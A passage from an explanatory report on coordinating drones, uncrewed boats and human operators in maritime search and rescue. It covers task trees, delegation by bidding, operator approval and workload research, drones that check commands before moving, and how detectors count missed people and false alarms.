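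By 2021, the arena was using task specification trees to describe missions. The leaves of a tree are actions, such as flying to a point or scanning an area. The inner nodes control when the actions happen. A sequence node runs its branches in order, and a concurrent node runs them at the same time. A test-if node chooses a branch according to a condition, a select node tries branches until one succeeds, and a loop node repeats a branch until a condition ends it. A try node handles errors. A monitor node keeps checking a condition while the mission runs and can start another task once the condition is definitely true or false.

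Other nodes involve people. A query node sends a person a question, an approval node waits for an operator to accept something, and a "do" node gives a person a task. A goal node specifies only the desired result, and a planning program fills in the steps.

Part of the capsize mission might look like this:

```
Loop: until the mission coordinator ends the search
└─ Concurrent
   ├─ Monitor: if the battery falls to its reserve, fly home
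   │  └─ Sequence
   │     ├─ Fixed-wing drone scans zone A for 89 minutes
   │     └─ Fixed-wing drone scans zone B for 31 minutes
   └─ Sequence
      ├─ Quadcopter inspects an object near the hull
      ├─ Query to operator: is this a missing person?
      └─ Test-if: the answer is yes
         └─ Concurrent
            ├─ Quadcopter stays overhead until pickup
            ├─ Sequence
            │  ├─ Approval by operator: drop the float?
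            │  └─ Quadcopter drops the float
            └─ Do: lifeboat crew bring the person aboard
```

The tree makes some omissions easy to see. Whoever writes it has to give the loop a stopping condition, which a spoken order might leave out. A test-if node can return "unknown" as well as true or false, but this draft has no branch for an operator who looks at the picture and can't tell. The missing branch should probably have the quadcopter descend for a closer look.

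Each node can also carry constraints, such as an earliest start or a latest finish, which determine how much freedom a vehicle has. *High-level Mission Specification and Planning for Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems using Delegation* (Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström, 2013) gives the example of an aircraft that must scan an area from a height of 30 to 50 metres and then land at either of two bases or in an alternative area. Because the order leaves the exact height and landing place open, the aircraft can adapt to a change without asking the operator. If the operator fills in every value, the aircraft has no discretion. Operators can therefore control autonomy more precisely than with a single on/off setting, for example by fixing the line spacing in zone A and leaving the return route to the drone.

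### From a camera to a negotiating drone

Few rescue services could make every vehicle run the same software, and WARA-PS didn't require it. The 2021 system had four types of agent, its term for any participant in the team. Each type in the table can do everything the types above it can.

| Agent type | What it adds | Possible example in the capsize |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor agent | Sends data and a regular signal that it is working | A fixed camera on the headland |
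| Direct execution agent | Carries out one task at a time, which an operator can start, pause or stop | The surface vehicle, running its maker's software |
| Tree execution agent | Carries out a tree that somebody has already assigned to it | The fixed-wing drone |
| Delegation agent | Negotiates over tasks and can create new parts of a tree | The two quadcopters |

Software running outside a vehicle can add abilities that the vehicle lacks. Saab's Piraya, a small uncrewed boat, was a direct execution agent, but a program on a ground station or in the cloud could store its task tree and send it the tasks one by one. This lets a company join a mission without revealing how its boat works. If the connection fails, however, the boat does not have the rest of its plan, so a coordinator would need to know which vehicles carry their own trees.

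### Asking, bidding and accepting

Delegation agents divide a tree among themselves in two phases. Suppose the operator wants one quadcopter to check a floating object and another to look along the rocks, both within five minutes. Quadcopter 1 is two minutes from the object and three from the rocks. Quadcopter 2 is three minutes from the object and eight from the rocks, and the flight between the two places takes five minutes.

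The operator's ground station sends out the tree. Each candidate's software first checks its capabilities and rejects the task if they fall short, for example if a drone has no suitable camera. It then checks whether the battery, the deadline and the tasks it has already accepted leave room for this one, and rejects the task if they don't. An agent that accepts a node with branches beneath it has to find an agent for each branch, so the same process repeats down the tree.

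When several candidates could do a task, they bid for it. *Complex Task Allocation in Mixed-Initiative Delegation* (Landén, Heintz and Doherty) defines a bid as the extra cost of taking on the task, given everything the vehicle has already agreed to do. If the cost is time, and quadcopter 1 bids two minutes for the object while quadcopter 2 bids three, quadcopter 1 provisionally gets it.

Quadcopter 1 can't visit both the object and the rocks within five minutes, and quadcopter 2 needs eight minutes to reach the rocks. The software therefore goes back and reassigns the object to quadcopter 2, leaving quadcopter 1 free to visit the rocks. Both drones arrive after three minutes. These assignments stay provisional, because a problem further down the tree could still undo them.

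The second phase begins when the operator sees the proposed assignment and schedule. Nothing starts unless the operator accepts the proposal. The system then asks the vehicles for a final commitment and gives them exact values, such as start times. A drone that has accepted a task should report if it can no longer do it, as under Australia's rules for handing over part of a search.

The framework also treats people as agents. Doherty and colleagues describe all agents as conceptually equal, with no fixed hierarchy, so the chain of control can differ between missions and change during one. This is convenient for software but awkward for a rescue service, which already has a chain of command. A quadcopter's software could send the lifeboat crew a request to pick somebody up, but the skipper has to judge whether the sea allows it, and a lack of reply shouldn't count as agreement. Before using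 such a system, a service would have to write down who may delegate which tasks to whom. A request to redirect the lifeboat, for instance, could go through the on-scene coordinator.

### Central planning or bidding

The alternative is for one planner, human or software, to collect all the information and assign every task. Without the five-minute deadlines, the two methods give different results. In the bidding, quadcopter 1 still wins the object with its bid of two minutes. It also wins the rocks, because it bids five extra minutes against quadcopter 2's eight. It reaches the rocks after seven minutes, while quadcopter 2 stays idle. A central planner trying to finish as early as possible would send both drones at once and finish in three minutes.

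The bidding system can leave a drone idle without breaking any of its rules. Landén and colleagues designed their method to find an assignment that satisfies every constraint, if one exists, and to stop at the first it finds. The bids only determine which candidates it tries first, and each bid covers a single node and leaves out the branches below it. People can improve the result by stating the deadlines that matter. They can also reject a poor schedule in the second phase if they notice that a drone is idle.

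Finding a valid assignment can also take a while. With five vehicles and ten tasks that any of them could do, there are almost ten million possible assignments. The software skips many that can't work, and sensible bids often help it find a good one early, but on a tightly constrained mission it could still be searching while people are in the water.

Bidding is most useful where a central planner wouldn't know enough. Doherty and colleagues point out that the person designing a mission may not know every aircraft's flight limits, and that some vehicles may already have tasks from another mission. With bidding, each vehicle calculates its bid from its own details, which it would otherwise have to send to a central planner and keep up to date. The two approaches can also work together, and Doherty and colleagues combined an automated planner with delegation.

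Neither approach divides the search well unless somebody gives it the right goal. If vehicles bid their flying time, the bids don't reflect zone A's priority over zone B, and if zone B is closer, the lowest bid may be for the wrong zone. For the capsize, the mission coordinator should use search theory to set the zones and the effort for each, then put them in the tree as constraints. Bidding can decide smaller matters, such as which quadcopter inspects an object, though with only five uncrewed vehicles, an experienced on-scene coordinator might do that just as quickly by radio. The case for bidding is stronger with a larger team, or when vehicles join and leave during the search.

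### What the demonstrations at Gränsö showed

An early summary, Linköping University's *Delegation‐Based Collaboration*, reported that the complete delegation system had run in simulation but only parts of it had flown. The arena's first public demonstration at sea was in 2018. According to Westman Svenselius, one drone filmed from above while another followed a Piraya across the water. The vehicles confirmed that they could carry out the mission, and the man acting as rescue leader then gave them permission to start. The wind was close to the system's limit, but the safety operators for the boat and the drones never had to step in.

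The acting leader worked for Saab Kockums, which developed the Piraya, so he probably knew its abilities far better than a duty coordinator would. The demonstration showed that the vehicles could accept a task and carry it out together in a strong wind, but it didn't test whether a coastguard officer could run them.

In September 2019, the team responded to a staged alarm by passing the task from one vehicle to the next, much as a mixed rescue team would. According to WASP, a fixed-wing drone found an area of interest and sent its coordinates to two quadcopters, which searched the area, identified people in the water and called an uncrewed Piraya boat to help. WASP states that all the vehicles moved and made decisions autonomously, and its account mentions no human approval between the alarm and the boat's departure. The account also does not report search times or the numbers of missed people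 and false alarms. This single success, in front of about 100 participants, shows that the handovers can work but is not enough to estimate how often they do.

A quadcopter's short flight time limits which tasks it can accept, so researchers at the arena also worked on landing quadcopters on moving boats. By 2021, they had tested the landing platform and positioning equipment on a naval patrol craft. They tested the full landing method outdoors, in mild to moderate wind, by landing a real quadcopter on a simulated boat. If the method works on a real deck in a rough sea, a drone could recharge near the search area and bid for tasks much further from shore.

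The 2021 system is several years old, and work at the arena has continued since. *Hastily Formed Knowledge Networks and Distributed Situation Awareness for Collaborative Robotics* (2021) extended delegation from physical tasks to gathering information, for teams of people and robots that come together at short notice. WASP's *Explorative learning in practice at this year's WARA PS demonstration week* describes exhibits on drone swarms, people working with AI, and search and rescue. WASP's *Demo week 2025 advancing collaboration in public safety* (2025) reports live demonstrations with mixed teams of vehicles and a workshop on human-AI teams in crisis response.

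In May 2026, 39 organisations brought more than 30 vehicles to Gränsö. Six teams entered a new drone challenge, in which one drone flew high to identify moving objects on the ground and another followed the one with the highest priority. According to WASP, the priorities changed during the exercise, so the drones had to adapt in flight. The changes made the exercise more like a real rescue than a fully scripted one would be, but it took place over land and WASP's account doesn't include the teams' results. Rescue is also no longer the arena's only purpose. WASP's *WARA PS demonstration week 2026* advertised the September event as a contribution to Sweden's "total defence", its combined military and civil preparedness.

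### Teams that have never worked together

The vehicles at Gränsö use common message formats that engineers agreed on beforehand. But in a large emergency, help may come from services, companies and countries that have never held exercises together.

In November 2017, the Argentine Navy lost contact with the submarine ARA San Juan, which had 44 people aboard. Other countries sent ships, aircraft and underwater vehicles, and searchers found the wreck a year later. *Cooperative Marine Operations via Ad Hoc Teams* (Carlucho, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes the search as chaotic: systems from different manufacturers worked independently, vehicles didn't share information, and searchers surveyed several areas repeatedly. The paper mentions the case briefly, to motivate its research, and gives no figure for the time wasted.

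Searching the same area twice can be worthwhile. In the worked example, the best plan gives zone A a coverage of 1.33, so the drone passes over much of it more than once. Repetition is wasteful when the second crew doesn't know about the first search, or knows that a vehicle went there but not how well it could detect the target. A coordinator needs each searcher's track, times and likely sweep width to revise the map after a failed search.

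Carlucho and colleagues want vehicles to be capable of ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating without prior arrangements with partners they have not encountered before. A vehicle might, for instance, watch what its partners do and match them to a known type. Some methods can already handle an unknown number of partners, but they assume that each machine can observe the whole situation, and researchers have mostly developed them for machines with few possible actions. Underwater, a vehicle has noisy sensors, an uncertain position, and a slow, low-bandwidth communication channel, and its partners may include a buoy that can't move. The 2022 article presents these problems as a research agenda and reports no trials.

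A rescue service can't wait for that research and may not need it. The sensor agent at WARA-PS is a good model for a newcomer because a visiting vehicle only has to report its position and what it detects. If a fishing boat and a neighbouring force's drone joined the search for the two people from the capsize, the on-scene coordinator could give each a separate area by radio. Each would report the track it actually followed, along with the time, height, speed, sensor and visibility. The fishing crew could record this in a notebook. The coordinator could then enter both searches on the same probability map as the team's own flights, using a cautious sweep width for the unfamiliar drone.

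## Deciding what people approve and how many vehicles they supervise

Each vehicle added to a search brings more decisions, and the people running the search have limited attention. If software asked an operator to approve every turn, a question about a casualty could be left waiting behind a dozen about search lines. But without any approval step, a quadcopter might drop its only float beside a seal it had mistaken for a person. A rescue service has to choose which actions need a person's decision, then check that its people can keep up.

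### Choosing a human role for each action

A human is "in the loop" if the vehicle needs approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if the vehicle reports what it is about to do and goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it. In a third arrangement, the vehicle acts without any human decision and records what it did. The choice matters most when nobody answers, because an action that needs approval then doesn't happen, while one that is only open to veto goes ahead.

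A service can take its vehicles' actions one at a time and ask four questions about each:

1. How much harm would follow if the software were wrong? If the worst result is a slightly crooked search line, the action needs no human decision.
2. Could the team undo it? Harmful actions that nobody can reverse are candidates for approval. A veto may be enough for those the team can reverse.
3. How long can the action wait? The operator needs time to notice the request, understand it and answer. If the situation allows less than that, people have to decide beforehand, by writing a limit or a default into the mission definition.
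4. What can a person see or know that the machine cannot? If the answer is nothing, approval adds delay without adding a check, and the service needs another safeguard, such as a second sensor.

Human operators can, though not always, supply knowledge that a boat's software and maps lack. For *Are Current Usability Methods Viable for Unmanned Surface Vehicles?*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine engineers and users of uncrewed boats in China and watched three jobs on the water. Experienced operators knew that a boat could push slowly through floating branches, which its software treated as a wall. They also knew about fishing nets, temporary channel closures and riverbanks that moved 15 to 20 metres between seasons, which the maps often missed. In 2023, one operator avoided a collision near the mouth of the Yangtze by radioing a cargo ship and waking its captain.

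On rivers more than 200 metres wide, the autopilot held a straighter line than operators could, because they often struggled to tell the boat's bow from its stern. The three jobs were surveys and inspections, so a rescue service would need its own list. It could start by asking its operators when they take over and why.

For the capsized boat, the four questions might give these answers:

| Action | If the software is wrong | Time available | What a person may add | Human role |
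|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing drone corrects its search line for wind | A narrow gap, easy to search again | Seconds | Nothing | No decision |
| Quadcopter climbs to avoid the other quadcopter | A brief loss of view, or a collision | Seconds | Nothing in time | No decision; people set the minimum separation beforehand |
| Underwater vehicle repeats a blurred sonar line | A few minutes lost | Minutes, but the link may be down | Little | No decision; it reports afterwards |
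| Fixed-wing drone leaves zone A early | Poor coverage near the hull, which it can go back and fix | A minute or two | A new sighting or phone call | Veto within 60 seconds |
| Quadcopter drops its float | The only float is gone | Under a minute if someone is struggling | Whether this is a person in trouble | Approval |
| Quadcopter leaves a casualty to change batteries | The team may lose the person | Minutes, if the drone asks early | How soon the lifeboat will arrive | Approval, until the battery reserve rule applies |

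Releasing the float is the hardest case because waiting for approval can also do harm. A swimmer may go under before the operator answers, so the request should go to the top of the operator's list and include a picture. If the operator still can't answer quickly enough, the service might let the drone release the float by itself under narrow conditions that people agreed on beforehand.

The table leaves out decisions that no vehicle should propose, such as whether to suspend the search. It also leaves out the 30-metre propeller rule, because that is a hard limit.

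### Estimating how many vehicles one person can supervise

A veto is of little use if the operator is busy with another vehicle when the announcement appears. The usual measure for estimating the operator's load is fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* relates this number to how long a robot can keep working and how long each interaction takes.

In a common version of the formula, neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Suppose a quadcopter can search alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. During those 120 seconds, the operator can give 30 seconds each to four other quadcopters, and returns to the first just as it needs help. Counting the first one, that makes five:

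FO = NT / IT + 1 = 120 / 30 + 1 = 5

This timetable works only if the operator is never late. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT), during which a vehicle needs help and isn't getting it. The operator may be dealing with another vehicle, or may not have noticed the problem. If each quadcopter waits 30 seconds on average, the estimate falls to three:

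FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1 = 120 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 3

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. In the harder of two sessions, waiting reduced the estimated capacity by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on which version of the decision software people used. Most of the waiting, 63 per cent in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, happened because operators did not realise that a drone needed attention, and queues were a minor cause.

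The smallest loss, 36 per cent, occurred when the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Using a veto therefore reduced the operators' work, but they still had to notice when something else went wrong. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

Cummings and Mitchell present even the corrected figure as an upper limit. It applies to identical vehicles that work independently, whereas one find in the capsize would create work for several vehicles at once. If four requests arrive together and each takes 30 seconds, the operator reaches the last one after 90 seconds, when the 60-second default in the mission definition has already taken effect. Waiting also tends to grow as vehicles are added, so a delay measured with three drones will underestimate the delay with six.

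Under the first formula, the operator is also busy all the time. Earlier studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that performance suffers badly once people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the five-quadcopter example, each aircraft takes 20 per cent of the operator's time, so this limit alone would reduce the number to three.

Averages also overstate how many vehicles one operator can supervise in the most important minutes, just after a find. When an operator flies a quadcopter by hand over a floating object, the quadcopter's neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is one. The service should therefore have enough operators for those few minutes. For the capsize, I would suggest one operator for the quadcopters and another for the other three vehicles, with the second ready to take over a quadcopter if both quadcopters need close attention.

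### People guiding a planner

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues (2011) tested what a person adds to vehicles that can plan for themselves. In the simulation, three drones, one of them armed, and an uncrewed surface vehicle had to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks by bidding, much as the delegation agents at WARA-PS do. The operator chose which tasks to include in the plan, could add a search of a neglected area, and had to approve each new plan.

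Thirty-one people each completed three ten-minute sessions, in which the software offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Only nine followed the instruction to review the plans when prompted. The researchers analysed only those nine, comparing them with an operator who accepted every plan and never added a search.

The nine operators changed about 30 per cent of the plans and found up to 50 per cent more targets than the obedient operator. They also covered up to 30 per cent more area when new plans came every 30 or 45 seconds, but no more at 120 seconds. People were good at judging where to look and when to go back. They made no measurable difference to tracking, which the software managed 79 to 99 per cent of the time. Nor did they measurably change the number of hostile targets destroyed, where most of the work followed fixed rules.

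The 50 per cent figure is a best case because the nine were the strongest performers of the 31, and because the planner planned only four waypoints ahead and could easily miss a distant area that a person would notice. A newer planner may leave less to correct. Still, this division of work makes sense for the capsize, since the operator could direct drones to the water beyond the headland while software keeps a camera on someone already found. The service would have to test that tracking at sea first.

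### One person and a hundred robots

One person supervised many more vehicles in OFFSET, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. At an army training site in November 2021, a commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed ground robots and drones through a mock town. In one shift, a single commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated.

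This was possible because the commander gave orders to groups of vehicles. If the order was to survey a building, for example, the software would pick nearby vehicles with the right cameras, plan their routes and replace drones with low batteries. Every five seconds, another program estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. It classed 3.2 per cent of its 12,181 estimates as overload.

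The result doesn't mean that one coastguard officer could search with a hundred drones. Only two commanders took part, both of whom had worked on the project since 2017, and other people changed batteries, watched for safety and relayed messages. Printed tags that the robots could easily read stood in for people and objects, so the commanders didn't have to decide whether a blurred shape was a person. A rescue operator would spend much more of their time checking detector alerts. The researchers couldn't use eye tracking with the headset, so they used averages from a model for the visual workload, although watching was a large part of the job.

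Problems with the system could be more demanding for commanders than the number of vehicles they supervised. The longest overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came while the communications network was failing and the team was restarting its system with 30 simulated vehicles, far fewer than the commanders handled at other times. One commander described "flying blind" when position reports were at least half a minute old. The same commander felt overloaded when the software could no longer be trusted to choose vehicles, because it mixed real drones with simulated ones and a wrong choice could endanger the safety crew.

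Pressure from onlookers also mattered. When important visitors came one day, the commander began clearing blocked vehicles by hand instead of giving them the usual time to get free on their own. The program classed 16 per cent of the estimates as overload while the visitors watched and about 5 per cent after most had left. A rescue coordinator with senior officers in the room might feel the same urge to step in. According to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams said in a statement that the work was a first step, not "a final solution".

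Newer studies report smaller numbers. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a three-dimensional map in a headset. The pilots kept a good grasp of the situation with five to ten drones, but with more they tended to wait for alerts and react to them. Six pilots are too few to establish a general limit, and inspecting a stationary building differs from searching for a drifting casualty.

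The number of drones also changes during a search as batteries run down. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones and asked which colour of drone had disappeared. People's reported workload tended to stay high after a small decrease in the number of drones, and increases of eight or more made their answers less accurate. The task was much simpler than a rescue, but the results suggest adding drones a few at a time and not assuming that an operator's workload falls as soon as one lands.

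### Alerts, trust and taking over

Software can help people notice problems, but it can also distract them from more important ones. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the display highlighted busy periods in the schedule and suggested ways to avoid them. People using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones, which then waited longer for help. Pilots had a similar problem with early versions of FleetScape, in which the map zoomed in on whichever drone they selected and followed it. They complained that they lost sight of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues made the zoom gentler.

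Touch alerts may interfere less with what people are watching. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people supervised ground and aerial vehicles during rare hazards. They rated their own situation awareness higher with touch alerts, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual alerts alone, and their workload didn't increase. People can feel well informed and still miss something, so a rescue service should also measure how quickly its operators respond. It should reserve the strongest alert for events that can't wait, such as a drone about to leave a casualty.

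Over-trust means accepting what the software proposes without enough checking. The obedient operator in the planner experiment did this on purpose and found up to a third fewer targets than the people who sometimes disagreed. Under-trust was common in that experiment. Of the 31 participants, 22 at least sometimes ignored the prompts to review new plans, and they performed worse than the other nine.

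Showing people more of the software's reasoning has limits as a remedy. In *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, Wang (2023) tested displays for a simulated wilderness search. In the first of two studies, extra detail made people feel they understood the software better, but only up to a point. The most detailed display led to the most accurate but slowest decisions. Almost any reasonable explanation raised trust quickly, so people may come to trust the software before they understand it, which is worrying if it is wrong. In the second study, the most detailed of the fixed displays did best on both trust and understanding, so the right amount of detail probably depends on the task.

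For the float, the operator might need only the picture, its age, and the drone's confidence that it shows a person. A mission coordinator deciding whether to leave zone A has more time and could use the full probability map.

Taking control after a long period of watching is also difficult, because the operator has to work out what the vehicle is doing and why before changing anything, and may not realise which control mode it is in. Boredom can weaken situation awareness as much as overload can. Chen and colleagues recorded heart rate and skin response in their 18 volunteers and found greater strain when an automated plan failed and the person had to step in again.

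Boats also take time to respond. One company told Peng and colleagues that a sharp change of course from 30 knots takes about 15 seconds, because the operator has to slow down, turn and then reapply power. At 30 knots, a boat covers about 230 metres in that time. An operator who first notices a problem when a swimmer is 100 metres ahead can't be the main protection, so the boat needs to slow down by itself well before then.

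FleetScape lets a pilot fly only one drone by hand at a time, while the others continue their tasks, return home or hold position. A rescue service could copy this and have the display show the vehicle's mode, its current task and the reason for the handover. Regular shift changes and practice takeovers would also help, especially for people who watch slow boats for hours.

### When the operator's command is wrong

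Most of these safeguards have a person checking a machine, but operators also make mistakes. They may misjudge a distance or lose track of which way a drone is facing, and speech recognition errors may change their orders. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a drone treat an operator's orders as requests and check them before moving. The work comes mainly from the University of Notre Dame.

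The operator first pairs with one drone, which turns to face them. "Go right" then means the operator's right. The operator can speak, gesture or press a button. Each request can move the drone only a short distance, for example up to one metre sideways or half a metre up or down, and the drone has to stay within a set distance, such as five metres, of a recorded anchor point.

The software interprets the request and estimates its confidence that it has understood. It then predicts the drone's path and checks four things:

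- The path keeps enough clearance from the ground and obstacles.
- It keeps enough distance from the predicted paths of other drones.
- The distance, speed and rate of turn are within the drone's limits.
- The software is confident enough about the request, the drone's position and the terrain map, and its information about nearby drones is recent.

If the path is too close to an obstacle, the software shortens it until it is safe, or rejects the request if no safe version exists. It also rejects a request if its confidence in its interpretation is too low. The software keeps checking while the drone moves, and if the drone is about to break a limit, it stops and hovers. It can then return to the anchor point.

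Suppose the operator tells a quadcopter to move one metre right for a better view of a casualty, but only 60 centimetres of safe space remain before a cliff. The drone would move 60 centimetres and stop. If the wind garbled the order, the drone would stay where it was.

The laboratory results are preliminary. The researchers built a prototype that accepted all three kinds of input and controlled a simple simulated drone. When they put obstacles in the drone's way, the system stopped or shortened the movement. They report no success rates, so it's unclear how often the system blocked a safe request or allowed a dangerous one. They tested gestures only at close range in ideal conditions, and the model doesn't yet account for wind, GPS drift or communication delays. Waves and a lifeboat's moving mast would also cause problems, since a terrain map doesn't show either.

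### Whether a machine should be able to refuse

A machine that can reject a command may seem to weaken human authority. The operator remains responsible for the mission but can't make the drone move, and the machine may be wrong. The boats in China treated passable branches as walls, and a software altitude limit hindered the Boulder team's mountain search. In an emergency, a person may have good reason to risk losing a drone to save somebody.

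Carrying out every command doesn't always preserve human authority. If the software mishears "go back" as "go forward", obeying the misheard order does the opposite of what the operator wanted. People also chose the software's limits, usually with more time to think than an operator has during a rescue. Rescue organisations already accept refusals from one another, for example under Australia's rules for handing over part of a search.

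The objection is strongest when a refusal is based on a doubtful map or on a limit that protects only the equipment. Nelson and colleagues' list of requirements doesn't include a way for the operator to override a refusal. A rescue service could add an override for limits that protect only the drone, and require a second, deliberate confirmation. Limits that protect swimmers, crews or other aircraft should be harder to change, and the service should decide in advance whether anyone may waive them during a mission.

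When the system refuses a command, it also has to do so quickly and give a specific reason. If the message is "Blocked: terrain map shows a cliff 60 centimetres to the right" rather than just "Blocked", an operator who can see open air there can question the map. Commands to stop or hold should need much less checking than commands to move, although stopping isn't always safe for a boat in a current or a fixed-wing drone, which has to keep flying.

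## Detecting people and confirming a find

An operator can approve a float drop only after a person or software has spotted someone in the water. In the capsize scenario, suppose the fixed-wing drone's software marks an orange speck in zone A. The speck could be a survivor in a lifejacket, an empty lifejacket or a fishing buoy, and the team has to find out which before it sends its only lifeboat.

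### From a speck to a casualty

The detector, the software that marks the speck, draws a box around part of the picture and gives it a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Tracking software then links the boxes from successive frames, so an object in 20 frames becomes one alert with one position. A quadcopter takes a second look from lower down and at a different angle. The operator compares the pictures and decides whether they show a person. If they do, the on-scene coordinator sends the lifeboat while the quadcopter stays overhead. Only the lifeboat crew can confirm whether this is one of the two missing people.

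An alert needs to include the time of the sighting as well as the position. A one-knot current carries a person about 31 metres a minute, so a quadcopter that arrives five minutes after the sighting should search about 150 metres down-current of the reported position. If it searches the reported position instead, it may find empty water, and the team may wrongly dismiss the sighting.

Italian mountain rescuers followed much the same steps in July 2025 while searching for a climber who had disappeared on Monviso the previous September. According to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, drones took 2,600 images of 183 hectares in five hours. Software analysed them in an afternoon and picked out a cluster of red pixels. NDTV's *Hiker missing for nearly a year found after AI spots his helmet* reports that the team flew a drone back to check that the pixels were a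 helmet, then sent photographs and measurements to the coordination centre, which dispatched a helicopter to recover the body.

Each check removes false alarms, but it can also discard a real person. If the detector, the second look and the operator each recognise 90 per cent of the people they are shown, only about 73 per cent get through all three. An operator who can't tell whether an alert shows a person should therefore ask for another picture before rejecting it.

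### Why a person in the water is hard to see

Often only the head and shoulders of a person in the water are above the surface. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (Ning and Vandewalle, 2026) shows an example from a public set of drone rescue videos in which the person takes up about 23 by 26 pixels, or one three-thousandth of the picture. Shrinking the frame for the detector reduced this to about 8 by 9 pixels. Waves can also hide a head completely, and whitecaps can look like heads.

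Poor light makes this worse because the camera needs a longer exposure. In a tenth of a second, a drone flying at 72 km/h moves two metres, which can blur a person's head across several times its width.

Glare hides people and creates false alarms. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) added simulated sun glint to drone pictures of staged rescues on land. The share of people that one detector found then fell from 88 to 63 per cent, and its false alarms rose from 33 to 655.

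Thermal cameras work in the dark, but they measure heat at the surface and can't see through water. Wet hair and clothing cool towards sea temperature, so a swimmer may show up as a small, faint spot. *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that on land, thermal cameras may also miss people in insulated clothing and people who have died. A survival suit could similarly hide a person at sea.

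### Searching below the surface

Water absorbs and scatters light, so a camera in murky water may have to be within a metre or two of an object. Sound travels much further, at about 1,500 metres per second. Sonar sends a pulse and times the echo. An echo that returns after 0.04 seconds has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. As the vehicle moves, the echoes form a picture in which a solid object often appears as a bright patch with a dark shadow behind it. Higher frequencies show finer detail but don't reach as far.

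A rock can look much like a body on sonar, so the underwater vehicle would make a wide pass first, and the team would then inspect anything suspicious with a camera or a diver. Most finds on the seabed are recoveries of bodies rather than rescues. In the capsize, the exception is the hull, where somebody might be breathing in an air pocket that sonar can't image.

Lin, Wang and colleagues built a robot team that works in these two stages but uses cameras (*Coastal Underwater Evidence Search System with Surface-Underwater Collaboration*, 2024). An uncrewed boat tows a vehicle that films a wide area, software flags possible objects, and a six-legged robot on a cable takes a closer look. The researchers designed the system to find weapons, clothing and human remains, and list poor visibility among the main difficulties of such searches.

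### Counting misses and false alarms

Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of frames containing a person in which the detector marks that person. The false-positive rate is the share of frames without a person in which it marks something. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

Suppose the drone records 10,000 frames, of which 20 show a person, and the team can choose between two detectors:

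| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correct alerts | 18 | 14 |
| False alerts | About 100 | About 10 |
| Precision | 15% | 58% |
| Time to check all alerts, at 15 seconds each | About 30 minutes | About 6 minutes |

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the drone's 9,980 empty frames would produce about 100 false alarms. If half of the 10,000 frames showed a person, the same sensitive detector would have a precision of 99 per cent. Test collections can be closer to that balance than to a real search. For example, just over half of Ning and Vandewalle's test samples contain someone. A published precision figure is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect over a nearly empty sea.

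The frames are also not independent. At two frames per second, 20 frames last ten seconds, which could be a single pass over one person. The same glare or dark jacket can make the strict detector miss that person in every frame, whereas if the frames were independent, it would miss all 20 only about once in 29 billion passes. The 20 frames might also be 14 clear views of one person and six of another whom the detector never marks. Its recall would still be 70 per cent, but it would have found only half the people.

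A single object, such as a buoy, can set off dozens of false alarms. Good tracking merges them so that the operator dismisses the object only once. A service comparing detectors should ask for the share of people found on a complete pass and the number of separate false alarms per hour.

A false alarm may take up 15 seconds of the operator's attention or several minutes of a quadcopter's battery. If the detector misses someone, that person may die, and the coordinator will wrongly lower the estimated probability that someone is in that area. A sensitive detector is therefore preferable, as long as its false alarms don't delay the review of a real sighting by half an hour. The team can review the highest-scoring detections first and require more evidence before each larger response. A doubtful speck may justify diverting a quadcopter but not the lifeboat.

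### Test results from 2026

Detectors that do well on images like those they were trained on can do much worse in new places or bad light. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested this with mountain images from places excluded from training and with their own drone flights. The table compares their results with results from tests at sea and in simulated bad conditions.

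| Test | Conditions | People found |
|---|---|---|
| Ning and Vandewalle: MOBDrone rescue videos, at sea | Original video | 32–38% |
| Same videos, ordinary cameras | Simulated exposure of 0.1 seconds | 22–30% |
| Vinaykumar and Kamasani: HERIDAL and SARD images, on land | Clear daylight | 75–89% |
| Same images | Light reduced to 4.5%, a dim dusk | 0% |
| VisDrone images, city streets | Real dusk or night | 2 of 759 people |
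| Venkat and Anjali: HERIDAL images, on land | Places new to the detector | 45% |
| Their own flights | Person in red walking on pale gravel, 117 m below | In up to 92% of frames |
| Their own flights | Person in earth tones keeping still, 60–117 m below | In 0–7.5% of frames |

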